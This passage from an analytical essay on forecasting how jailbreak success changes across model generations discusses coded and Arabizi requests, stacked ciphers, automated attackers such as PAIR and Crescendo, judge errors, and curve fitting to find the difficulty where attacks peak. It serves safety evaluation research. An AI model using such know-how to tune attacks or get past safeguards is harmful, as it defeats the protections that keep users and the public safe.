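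Token count is a useful setting to vary because it has an obvious order, comes in fine steps, and can go as high as the model's context window allows. But long reasoning does not disguise the request, so the model may understand it at every length in that range. ASR might then rise and level off without falling, and a forecaster would have no decline to track.

Codes currently have better evidence for use in forecasting, because researchers have measured both success and comprehension across a range of settings, although stacked layers have the best within-model comparison. Varying dispersion (the number of letters replaced) gives finer steps, which locate the peak more precisely, and longer replacements can extend the scale once every letter is in code. An evaluator could reasonably vary dispersion and run each model with reasoning on and off.

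### Recording more than success

With a setting chosen, the evaluator needs to record comprehension, refusal and harmful success separately at each difficulty. If an attack can only succeed when the model understands the request, then at difficulty *d*

ASR(*d*) = *U*(*d*) × [1 − *R*(*d*)] × *H*(*d*),

where *U* is the share of requests that the model understands, *R* is the share of those that it refuses, and *H* is the share of the rest that get a relevant, harmful answer.

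Two models with the same ASR can have successors with very different ASRs. Suppose one model understands 90% of requests and refuses 80% of those, while another understands 20% and refuses 10% of those. If *H* is 90% for both, each has an ASR of about 16%. If their successors understand every request and nothing else changes, the first model's successor will have an ASR of 18% and the second's will have an ASR of 81%.

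Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, found a real case of this. They labelled 382 examples by hand, recording both whether the model understood the request and whether the attack worked. When the attack spread the request over several messages, ASR was 24.5% if the model could reply in plain English and 23.7% if it had to reply in code. Among requests the model understood, ASR was 26.7% for plain replies and 54.1% for coded ones. The overall ASRs don't show this difference because models struggled with the coded replies.

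Counting every refusal as a sign of understanding is a flawed measure, because a model may refuse a prompt that looks suspicious without having worked out what it asks for. Bin Safi (2026) points out in *Recoverable but Unused* that this measure is circular if the aim is to learn whether models refuse what they understand.

Bin Safi avoided the problem by testing comprehension without giving the model a chance to refuse. One test showed a model a harmful request in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, along with four similar candidate meanings. Instead of having the model write a reply, Bin Safi measured the probability it assigned to each answer. Small models often favour a particular answer position, so each correct answer appeared in all four positions in turn. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning 78.5% of the time. But when given harmful Arabizi requests in the normal way, it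 refused only 5% of them, compared with 94% of the same requests in Arabic script.

Across ten open models, 64.2% of replies to harmful Arabizi requests were off topic, so Arabizi is a less effective jailbreak than it may appear. Bin Safi also tested two other rewritings, and no model gave specific, usable harmful content in more than 4.5% of its replies to any of the three.

These models could work out what a request meant when asked, but usually didn't when just given the request. A quiz can therefore overestimate the comprehension limit. A better measure is whether the model replies sensibly to harmless requests in the same disguise and format as the attack. In Bin Safi's data, models that engaged with more of the harmless Arabizi requests also refused more of the harmful ones (correlation 0.96 across the ten models). This favours the optimist, though the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, also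 had the highest rate of specific harmful answers in Arabizi, at 4.0%. Refusals and harmful answers can both increase as irrelevant replies become rarer.

### Keeping everything else the same

Each model should be tested at the same settings, from plain English up to a difficulty at which it can no longer follow harmless requests. The range has to include plain English because some models already answer many undisguised harmful requests, as Maple and colleagues found with Mistral-7B. Using the same settings also keeps the comparison fair, because a model tested at 30 settings has more chances to produce a high score by luck than a model tested at five.

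Attack budgets need to match too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that stacked codes) compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model. The first attack led 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second could generate only one. When both could generate at most five, the second led 66% to 16%. The researchers had also cut the first attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

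They also sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded when the model answered each request once, but half did when it answered each one 100 times. Every evaluation of an attack should include a baseline in which undisguised requests get the same number of attempts. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit the disguise for successes that were due to repetition.

Saving the result of every attempt lets anyone recalculate the ASR for a smaller budget later. The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, also has to stay fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of one attempt on Llama 2 stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

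Reasoning mode is probably the most important setting to hold constant. If an evaluator tests an old model with reasoning off and its successor with reasoning on, the hump may move for the same reason it did on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the evaluator will mistake the shift for a difference between generations. A model with both modes should get a separate curve for each.

Other settings can matter almost as much. In the stacked-code experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had an ASR of 100% under one safety setting and 79.2% under a stricter one. Changing the layout of the prompt raised the single-layer ASR on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 1.6% to 19.8%. Bin Safi cites earlier work showing that the limit on reply length can shift ASR by up to 30 points.

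### How a judge can create a false trend

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* compared seven open models by sending each one 250 harmful prompts and scoring the replies with two judges. A rule-based judge counted an attack as successful unless the reply was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. A content judge, itself a language model, read the start of each reply and decided whether it gave harmful help.

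The choice of judge can change the apparent trend between model generations. Under the content judge, Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 17.2% and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, had 18.4%. Under the rule-based judge, the rates were 16.8% and 40.8%, which would suggest that the new generation was more than twice as vulnerable.

The list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, but Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones, so the judge missed at least 49 of its refusals. Those 49 replies account for about 20 points of the 24-point difference between the two models. The judge also counted many confused attempts at decoding as successes because they were long enough.

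The content judge has problems too. Nobody has yet checked it properly against human labels, and it is lenient because it counts partial help as harmful. Its average ASR across the seven models was 29.1%, but it gave only 2.6% of replies its stronger "harmful" label.

This matters for the study's correlation of −0.64 between model size and ASR, which was calculated from the content judge's scores. The rule-based judge's published scores give −0.63, so the apostrophe error hardly affects the result. But if only replies with the stronger label count as successes, the correlation becomes about +0.32. With only seven models, none of these figures is good evidence of a trend. Still, a forecaster who relied on them could predict that larger models will be safer or less safe, depending on whether partial answers count as successes.

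Coded attacks are especially prone to this kind of error because harder codes produce more garbled and irrelevant replies. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of refusals and 30% of garbled replies as successes. As the code gets harder and garbled replies replace refusals, the measured ASR will climb from 2% to 30% even if no attack ever works. Weaker models garble more, so they will also look more vulnerable than stronger ones at the same difficulty.

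A judge that only checks for refusal phrases can greatly overstate how often an attack succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. Their attack success rate was 96.0% with this kind of judge and 2.7% with one that considered content. On Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 reviewed replies had just translated the request back into English.

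A judge's false alarms do more damage when each request is attempted many times. If a judge mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly count 33% of requests as broken after 40 failed attempts each. Judges can also miss real successes. An ordinary language model may refuse to process harmful text, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used an uncensored model as its judge. If the target's reply is encoded, a program should decode it first, so that the judge's ability to read the code doesn't affect the score.

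Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target model and each attack. For a forecast, the evaluator should do this at each difficulty as well, by having people label a random sample of replies, including some that the judge called failures. With the resulting error rates, it is possible to correct the ASR of single attempts by rearranging the formula for expected ASR:

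α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the judge labels 90% of real successes and 10% of failures as successes, a measured ASR of 20% implies a true rate of about 12.5%. The correction becomes unreliable when the true rate is close to zero, because a small error in the estimated false-positive rate can then be larger than the true rate. True rates are often this low at the hardest settings, so people may need to read every apparent success there.

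## Fitting the curves and extrapolating to a stronger model

Measuring comprehension, refusal and harmful success at each difficulty gives the evaluator a set of curves for each model. To forecast how the next model will do, the evaluator has to summarize these curves in a few numbers and extrapolate those numbers.

### A model with two limits

Two numbers per model are enough for a simple version: the comprehension limit *c* and the recognition limit *s*. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. It uses the logistic function,

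S(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at *x* = 0. At difficulty *d*, the model follows a request with probability S(*c* − *d*), and the request escapes recognition with probability S(*d* − *s*). Each limit is now the difficulty at which the chance is 50%, instead of a sharp cut-off. The attack works only if both things happen, so for a single attempt

ASR(*d*) = S(*c* − *d*) × S(*d* − *s*).

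This is the earlier formula, built from understanding, refusal and harmfulness, in the special case where every answer that isn't a refusal counts as harmful.

Raising *d* lowers the first factor and raises the second. The slope of log S(*x*) is 1 − S(*x*), so the two effects cancel when S(*c* − *d*) = S(*d* − *s*), which means *c* − *d* = *d* − *s*. The peak therefore lies midway between the limits, at *d* = (*c* + *s*)/2. Both factors equal S((*c* − *s*)/2) there, which gives

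peak success = S((*c* − *s*)/2)².

Peak success depends only on the gap between the recognition limit and the comprehension limit. If the two limits coincide, peak success is still 25%, because neither limit is sharp. To reduce it to 1%, a developer would need a recognition limit about 4.4 units above the comprehension limit.

| Model | *c* | *s* | Best difficulty for the attacker | Peak success | Success at a fixed difficulty of 3.5 |
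|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 39% | 39% |
| B | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 67% | 58% |
| C | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 39% | 17% |
| D | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 14% | 3% |
| E | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 39% | 3% |

A represents today's model, and B, C and D represent three possible successors, all equally good at following disguised requests. Peak success rises to 67%, stays at 39% or falls to 14%, depending only on how the recognition limit changes. An evaluator can predict only *c* from growth in capability, so even a perfect forecast of capability would not show which of the three to expect. B resembles Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Nguyen and colleagues turned on reasoning, which improved comprehension and left the safeguards roughly unchanged.

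Both limits are four units higher in E than in A. The attack's success rate at a fixed difficulty of 3.5 falls from 39% to 3%, but an attacker who retunes to 7.5 still succeeds 39% of the time. The fixed attack succeeds 3% of the time against both D and E, although a retuned attack succeeds almost three times as often against E as against D.

### When multiplying goes wrong

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that, at a given difficulty, whether the model follows a request is independent of whether the safeguards recognise it, an assumption that can easily fail.

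A model that can't read a request has little basis for refusing it. Suppose a model can read half of the requests, refuses 80% of those, and refuses none of the rest. Its overall refusal rate is 40%, so 60% of requests seem to escape recognition. Multiplying that by the 50% it can read gives an ASR of 30%, but the true figure is 10%. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by calculating the escape rate only from requests that the model could read.

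Requests also differ. Suppose a model follows one half of the test set 90% of the time and its safeguards miss 10% of those requests, while for the other half the two figures are swapped. Both averages are 50%, and multiplying them gives an ASR of 25%, but the true ASR is 9%. Giving each request its own difficulty would help, but would require estimating many more numbers.

If Huang and colleagues' overload hypothesis is correct, the assumption would also fail, because the requests most likely to get past the safety check would be the ones the model has trouble following.

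### The same mathematics in exams and in METR's time horizon

The first factor, S(*c* − *d*), comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use to place students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a student's chance of answering correctly depends only on ability minus difficulty. Here the ability is the model's comprehension limit, *c*, and the difficulty is the attack's setting, *d*. The same formula applies to the safeguards, whose task is to recognise the request. They succeed with probability S(*s* − *d*), so they fail with probability S(*d* − *s*). The attacker needs the model to understand the request and the safeguards to miss it.

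METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the same idea to track progress on software tasks. It measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In version 1.1 of the method, the formula was

P(success) = S(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. With log *h* as the comprehension limit and log *t* as the difficulty, this is the comprehension curve again with an adjustable steepness.

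METR published the current version of its time horizon measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It still grades tasks by how long they take humans, but adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A single ability score evidently doesn't carry over from one kind of task to another, and a comprehension limit probably won't either. A model's limit for letter codes may be a poor guide to how it handles another kind of disguise, so each type of attack needs its own fit.

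Statisticians have had longer to examine version 1.1. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed its results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take a human between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

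The number of letters a code replaces could be uneven in the same way, since some letters are far more common than others. An evaluator can check this by using the models' results on harmless requests to estimate how hard each setting is, then plotting those estimates against the setting. The check only works for settings that at least one model can follow. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may bend beyond the longest tasks in the data, and the same problem arises for codes that no current model can follow.

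The analogy with exams works well for comprehension but poorly for recognition. A developer can train a model to recognise coded requests without making it more capable, whereas no defender changes an exam question or a software task. Exam success also only rises with ability, while attack success can rise or fall, so one ability number per model can't describe it.

### Estimating the limits for each model

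The evaluator first fits two curves for each model separately. For comprehension, the evaluator fits a falling logistic curve to the share of harmless requests that the model follows at each difficulty, and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses 50%. For recognition, the evaluator considers only the harmful requests that the model followed, and fits a rising curve to the share that got past the safeguards.

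Skipping this step and working backwards from the ASR curve can give the wrong limits. In that calculation, the position of the peak gives the midpoint of the limits and its height gives the gap between them, so a peak of 67% at a difficulty of 4.5 implies limits of 6 and 3. But if 42% of the answers that get past the safeguards are useless, the measured peak drops to 39%, and the same calculation gives limits of 5 and 4 instead.

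The illustration gives both curves the same steepness, which makes the hump symmetrical. The quadratics that Huang and colleagues fitted have the same fault. A real fit should let comprehension and recognition have different steepness. It is less obvious whether steepness should also vary between models. METR compared several kinds of curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting a model's results on that family. The logistic curve with one steepness for all models predicted best.

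Fitting a separate steepness for each model can produce odd results. METR took the data for Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, which lowered the model's estimated time horizon from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and without them it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. If a model occasionally garbles a plain-English request, those failures could distort its estimated comprehension limit in the same way.

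The evaluator also needs settings well above and well below each limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, which is wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. Similarly, if a model still follows the hardest code in the test, the data give little more than a lower bound on its comprehension limit. A model like Mistral-7B often complies with harmful requests in plain English, so its recognition limit probably lies below the bottom of the scale.

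Repeating the same request adds less information than it seems to. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent, a model's attempts at a given task would all have the same outcome about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. An evaluator who treats ten attempts at each of 50 requests as 500 independent results will get confidence intervals that are much too narrow. METR deals with this by bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the data. It resamples whole task families first, then tasks, then attempts. For an attack, the equivalent would be to resample types of request, then individual requests, then attempts.

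Errors that affect every model equally are harder to notice. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the time horizon's doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is fairly reassuring for estimating how fast horizons are growing, but less so for forecasting peak success, which depends on the gap between two limits measured by different tests. If the comprehension test overstates *c* by one unit for every model, the trend in *c* will be correct, but a true gap of 1 will look like 2, and a peak of 39% will look like 53%.

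### Drawing the line and testing it

The next step is to regress each limit on a capability score, in the simplest case by fitting one straight line to the models' values of *c* and another to their values of *s*. The line for *c* has a clear rationale, but the one for *s* is useful only if the developer's investment in safeguards continues to keep pace.

The forecast also depends on the choice of capability score. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has evenly spaced units, so a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability. Take three models that score 80%, 85% and 90% on a benchmark and have comprehension limits of 4, 5 and 6. A line through the raw scores predicts a limit of 7.0 for a model that scores 95%. If the evaluator first converts the scores to log-odds, which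 spread out values near 100%, the prediction is 7.9. With a recognition limit of 6, the predicted peak is 39% using raw scores and 52% using log-odds. The evaluator can't tell from three models which scale is right, so it makes sense to report both predictions.

Before extrapolating, the evaluator should test the method by holding out the newest available model, because the real forecast will also be about a model newer than any in the fit. The evaluator fits the lines to the older models and writes down the predicted limits and peak before looking at the newest model's results. The tests by METR and by Nguyen and Fithian held out tasks instead, so they show how well a curve predicts new tasks for a model already in the data, not how well it predicts a new model.

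The prediction should get both limits roughly right, because two errors can cancel out and still give the correct peak. Someone who expected model C from the table and got model E would have predicted the peak of 39% exactly. But they would have advised testing at a difficulty of 5.5, where the attack succeeds against E only about 17% of the time. The forecast should also beat the simple guess that the newest model will match the one before it. If the fitted lines do no better, there is little reason to trust them for a model further ahead.

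If the test goes well, the evaluator can refit the lines with the held-out model included and extrapolate to the next one.

### How little three models can support

A straight line has two unknowns, its slope and its intercept. Fitting one to *n* models leaves *n* − 2 degrees of freedom, which is the amount of information left over for judging how widely models scatter around the line. The standard 95% prediction interval for a new model is

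forecast ± *t* × *σ* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*\* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²),

where *σ* is the estimated scatter, *x*\* is the new model's capability score, and *x̄* is the average score of the models in the fit. The last term under the square root grows as the forecast reaches further beyond the data. The multiplier *t* is 12.7 with three models (one degree of freedom), 4.30 with four and 3.18 with five (three degrees of freedom). It would be 1.96 if the evaluator knew the scatter exactly.

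A forecast from three models can be very uncertain even when their results look very stable. Suppose the models have capability scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the gaps between their limits are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9, which give peak success rates of 37%, 42% and 37%. The best-fitting line is flat, and it predicts a gap of 1 and a peak of 39% for a model with a score of 4. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −4.7 to 6.7, which means the peak could be anywhere from about 1% to 93%.

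With five models at scores of 1 to 5 and the same estimated scatter and flat line, the interval for a model with a score of 6 is 23% to 55%. That is still wide, but a developer could use it for planning. Holding out the newest of the five models leaves four for the test forecast, so its interval will be fairly wide, and a result inside it would support the method only modestly.

The example fits a regression directly to the gap between the two limits. This is safer than forecasting each limit and subtracting, because the errors in the two forecasts may be related. The evaluator still needs the separate line for each limit to know which difficulty settings to try on the new model.

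The interval is as wide as 1% to 93%, despite three similar results, because three points often fall close to a line by luck, and the multiplier of 12.7 allows for that possibility. An evaluator with good outside evidence about the scatter, perhaps from other attacks on many more models, could reasonably use 1.96 instead and get an interval of 27% to 52%. The evaluator should then say that most of the precision comes from the outside evidence.

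Sending more requests to the same three models makes the estimate of each limit more precise without adding a degree of freedom. Counting one model twice, with reasoning on and off, doesn't add an independent data point either. Several models from one developer may provide less independent evidence than the same number from different developers, since they share training methods and safeguards.

The prediction interval also assumes that the line's slope stays the same. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She started from a long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year and raised her estimate a little in case progress had sped up. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.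 A forecaster who thinks the line could plausibly get steeper should therefore publish a second forecast with a steeper line.

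## Comparing with forecasts from capability and compute

A forecaster can also relate attack success directly to a model's general capability, or to the computing power that attackers and defenders use, without varying the attack's difficulty. Most such forecasts predict that more capable models will be harder to jailbreak. Huang and colleagues expected the opposite for their coded attack, so it matters whether the two sets of results conflict.

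### Success as a function of the capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) credits Ren and colleagues with being the first to quantify how jailbreak success relates to capability, and reports their finding that human-like jailbreaks worked less well on more capable models. Panfilov and colleagues also measured the attacker's capability.

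The researchers removed the refusal training from 22 open models so they would cooperate as attackers. The targets were the same 22 models with their refusal training intact, plus seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which made more than 600 attacker-target pairs. In all four attacks (PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo), the attacker model writes its prompts in ordinary language. The researchers used 50 HarmBench requests, allowed 24 or 25 attempts at each, and had a separate judge score every reply. For each pair, they kept the highest attack success rate (ASR) across the four attacks.

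They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose almost linearly with its score (rank correlation above 0.84). The highest ASR against each target declined gradually as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and dropped quickly above it. With four outliers excluded, a logistic curve fit these points with an R² of 0.83.

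The researchers then fitted a separate line for each target:

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*, where gap = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*).

Here *a* and *t* are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is the log-odds. The slope *k* measures how fast success changes with the gap between attacker and target, and the intercept *b* sets the ASR when they have the same score.

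The four outliers were early Llama models (all three sizes of Llama 2, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), which resisted attack far better than their MMLU-Pro scores suggest. Llama 2 70B and Qwen2.5 3B both score 0.33, but according to the fitted lines, an equally capable attacker would have an ASR of 5% against the Llama model and 84% against the Qwen model. Panfilov and colleagues think the cause is safety training. Llama 2 models are known to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training, meaning the developer trained it on attacks. Later Llama models follow the general trend. Leaving out the outliers is reasonable for describing that trend, but four of the 29 models were outliers, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether the next model will be one.

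Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether a curve fitted to one family of models could predict results on closed models left out of the fit. The Qwen2.5 curve came closest and matched the attack success rates on the Gemini and OpenAI models well. This is an advance on the work of Huang and colleagues, who made no such test. The evidence would be stronger if Panfilov and colleagues had picked the Qwen2.5 curve beforehand, because the Llama 3 curve predicted lower success and they could not have known which family the closed models would resemble.

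The researchers also tested the closed models with fewer attacks. To save money, they left out PAP and Crescendo and ran TAP with only the strongest attackers. PAP had done relatively well against the better-protected open models, so leaving it out may have made the closed models look more robust than they were.

### A forecast for human attackers

To forecast how human attackers will fare against future models, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. They used a median line across the targets, with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For a target that scores 0.95, the gap is 2.18 − 2.94, or about −0.77, so

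logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79 = −2.12,

which is an ASR of 11%. The same calculation gives 31% against a target that matches the human score and 49% against one that scores 0.85. On this forecast, human attackers become much less effective once models pass them on the exam.

The intercept of −0.79 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. It means that an attacker succeeds on 31% of requests against an equally capable target. But among the 23 targets with published lines, excluding the outliers, the median intercept is about +1.2, which means a success rate of 77%. Panfilov and colleagues don't explain the difference. The table compares their forecast with two alternatives. One uses the median slope (1.45) and median intercept (1.23) of those 23 targets, and the other uses the line for OpenAI's o3, the most capable target in the study.

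| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Published forecast | Medians of 23 targets | Line for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 49% | 87% | 76% |
| 0.898 | 31% | 77% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 53% | 49% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 9% | 15% |

Human success falls in every column, but a developer would plan very differently for 11% than for 53%. The o3 column is the least certain of the three, because the line fits o3's results poorly (R² = 0.29) and its slope may be too shallow. The logit of zero is infinite, so the researchers had to replace an ASR of 0% with a small positive number (1% for a test of 50 requests). This substitution flattens the line for a robust target, where many attackers fail completely.

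Targets also differ widely. Even without the outliers, the ASR of an equally capable attacker ranges from 18% to 95%, depending on the target. The confidence bands around each line don't include this variation because they come from resampling the attackers. The variation matters most when forecasting for a new target model.

### Scores close to the ceiling

A benchmark score near 100% is a weak basis for extrapolation. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.95 to 0.98 is nearly eight times as large as the step from 0.50 to 0.53, and it cuts the published ASR forecast from 11% to 2%. A few badly written exam questions could account for a three-point difference. If 3% of the answers in the exam's key were wrong, models that always gave the right answer would score 0.97, and the forecast ASR would stop falling at about 5%, however much the models improved.

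Panfilov and colleagues compared four ways of defining the gap. The log-odds version had an average R² of 0.64, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores did marginally better at 0.66. They chose log-odds because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models. The choice greatly affects the forecast. With the log ratio, the gap between a human at 0.898 and a model with a perfect score is only −0.11. Assuming the same intercept and a slope of 3, which is roughly as steep as the published line for models that score around 0.42, human ASR would fall from about 31% against an equally capable target to about 25% against a perfect one. With log-odds, it would fall to zero, and there is not yet enough data to tell which version is right.

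### Is a stronger target the same as a weaker attacker?

The forecast also assumes that raising the target's score has the same effect as lowering the attacker's. The researchers estimated each slope by keeping the target fixed and changing the attacker. Because the target's safeguards stayed the same, this is good evidence that more capable attackers do better, but the forecast keeps the attacker fixed and changes the target.

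The published lines allow a rough check of this assumption. For an attacker with a score of 0.50, the next table gives the ASR calculated from these lines against a smaller and a larger target from the same family.

| Family | Smaller target | Larger target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 22% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 52% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B) | 63% | 71% |
| Vicuna (7B and 13B) | 88% | 78% |
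| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 72B) | 96% | 85% |

ASR rises in the three Llama rows and falls in the other two. If a higher score protected the target as the formula assumes, ASR should fall clearly in every row. Each line comes from only 23 data points, so the individual figures are uncertain, but they give little support to the idea that capability alone makes a target safer.

The steep part of the overall decline comes from the closed models, which were the only targets clearly more capable than every attacker. They were also newer than most of the open models, had different safeguards, and faced fewer attacks. Any of these differences could explain part of the decline.

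The results on attackers are better supported, because they also held when the researchers ran PAIR on a second set of requests, ClearHarm, although success rates were higher there. The overall MMLU-Pro score may not be the best predictor of an attacker's success. Success correlated more strongly with the attacker's scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks depend on persuasion.

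### Model size and training compute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied how robustness changes as models grow and as attackers and defenders use more compute. Most of the experiments used classifiers, such as a model that labels emails as spam or not spam. An attack succeeded if adding a short string of text turned a correct label into a wrong one, which leaves little room for dispute about what counts as success. Using classifiers also made it possible to compare models ranging from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters, many of them far too small to give a useful answer to a harmful request.

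Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. In the Pythia family, the attack success rate on a film-review task fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to less than 20% for the largest. On the spam task, the rate was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million, and on a task about word lengths, model size seemed to make no difference. When the researchers sent harmful requests to Qwen2.5 chat models, the larger models were consistently more robust. They think this is because the chat models had received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

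*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about size after comparing three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, under two attacks. Larger models took more effort to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily increase to the same degree, and the benefit of size depended on the attack.

Spending more on the attack had a much more regular effect. Howe and colleagues modelled it as

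ASR / (1 − ASR) = 10^*b* × *C*^*a*,

where *C* is the attacker's compute and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds of success by 2^*a*. An evaluator who has measured a few cheap attacks can use this to estimate how a more expensive run of the same attack would do.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each example takes more compute to process.

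Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 2% after a given amount of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against adversarial training compute on logarithmic scales, where a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker must double compute whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so attack gained more than defence from each doubling. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training compute would force the attacker to use only 41% more.

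But the lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender, and the researchers suggest that defence could eventually get the advantage if this trend continues. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. It also depends on the defender having trained against the right attack. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the researchers moved the added text from the end of the prompt to 90% of the way through, but no model reliably did when they moved it to the beginning. A new code is probably at least as unfamiliar as text in a new position, so these results are a poor guide to how well adversarial training would hold up against a retuned code.

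### Letting the model reason for longer

Developers can also use more compute while the model is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before replying. Most of their tests had a clear rule, such as solving an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text, which the attacker used to try to change the answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, even though the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

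The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. More reasoning improved robustness, but much less than on the arithmetic tasks.

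In one of several exceptions, another language model that was free to rephrase harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request, so the target could answer without breaking its rules, but the judge still counted the answer as a success.

Another attack made the model reason less than usual, and worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Very long reasoning could also be a bad sign, because at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than on typical ones. The researchers call this "nerd sniping" and think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. It may be related to the finding by Zhao, Fu and colleagues that long reasoning about a harmless puzzle weakens refusal.

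Zaremba and colleagues think that extra compute, unlike in reasoning, has done little for robustness in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They cite Ren and colleagues, who found a negative correlation between pretraining compute and robustness on jailbreak benchmarks. Panfilov and colleagues seem to have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same study. Both could be right if the result depends on the type of jailbreak. Ren and colleagues found similar differences among other safety benchmarks. Scores on a test of ethical knowledge rose with capability (a correlation of 82.2%), while resistance to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, fell (−66.8%).

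Two follow-up studies narrowed the claim about reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the reasoning was hidden. If attackers had access to the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposed that extra reasoning helps more when the attack resembles the model's training data, and therefore helps most in models that are already robust. The o1 results may therefore not apply to coded requests, which probably look very different from anything in the safety training.

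### Why both trends can be right

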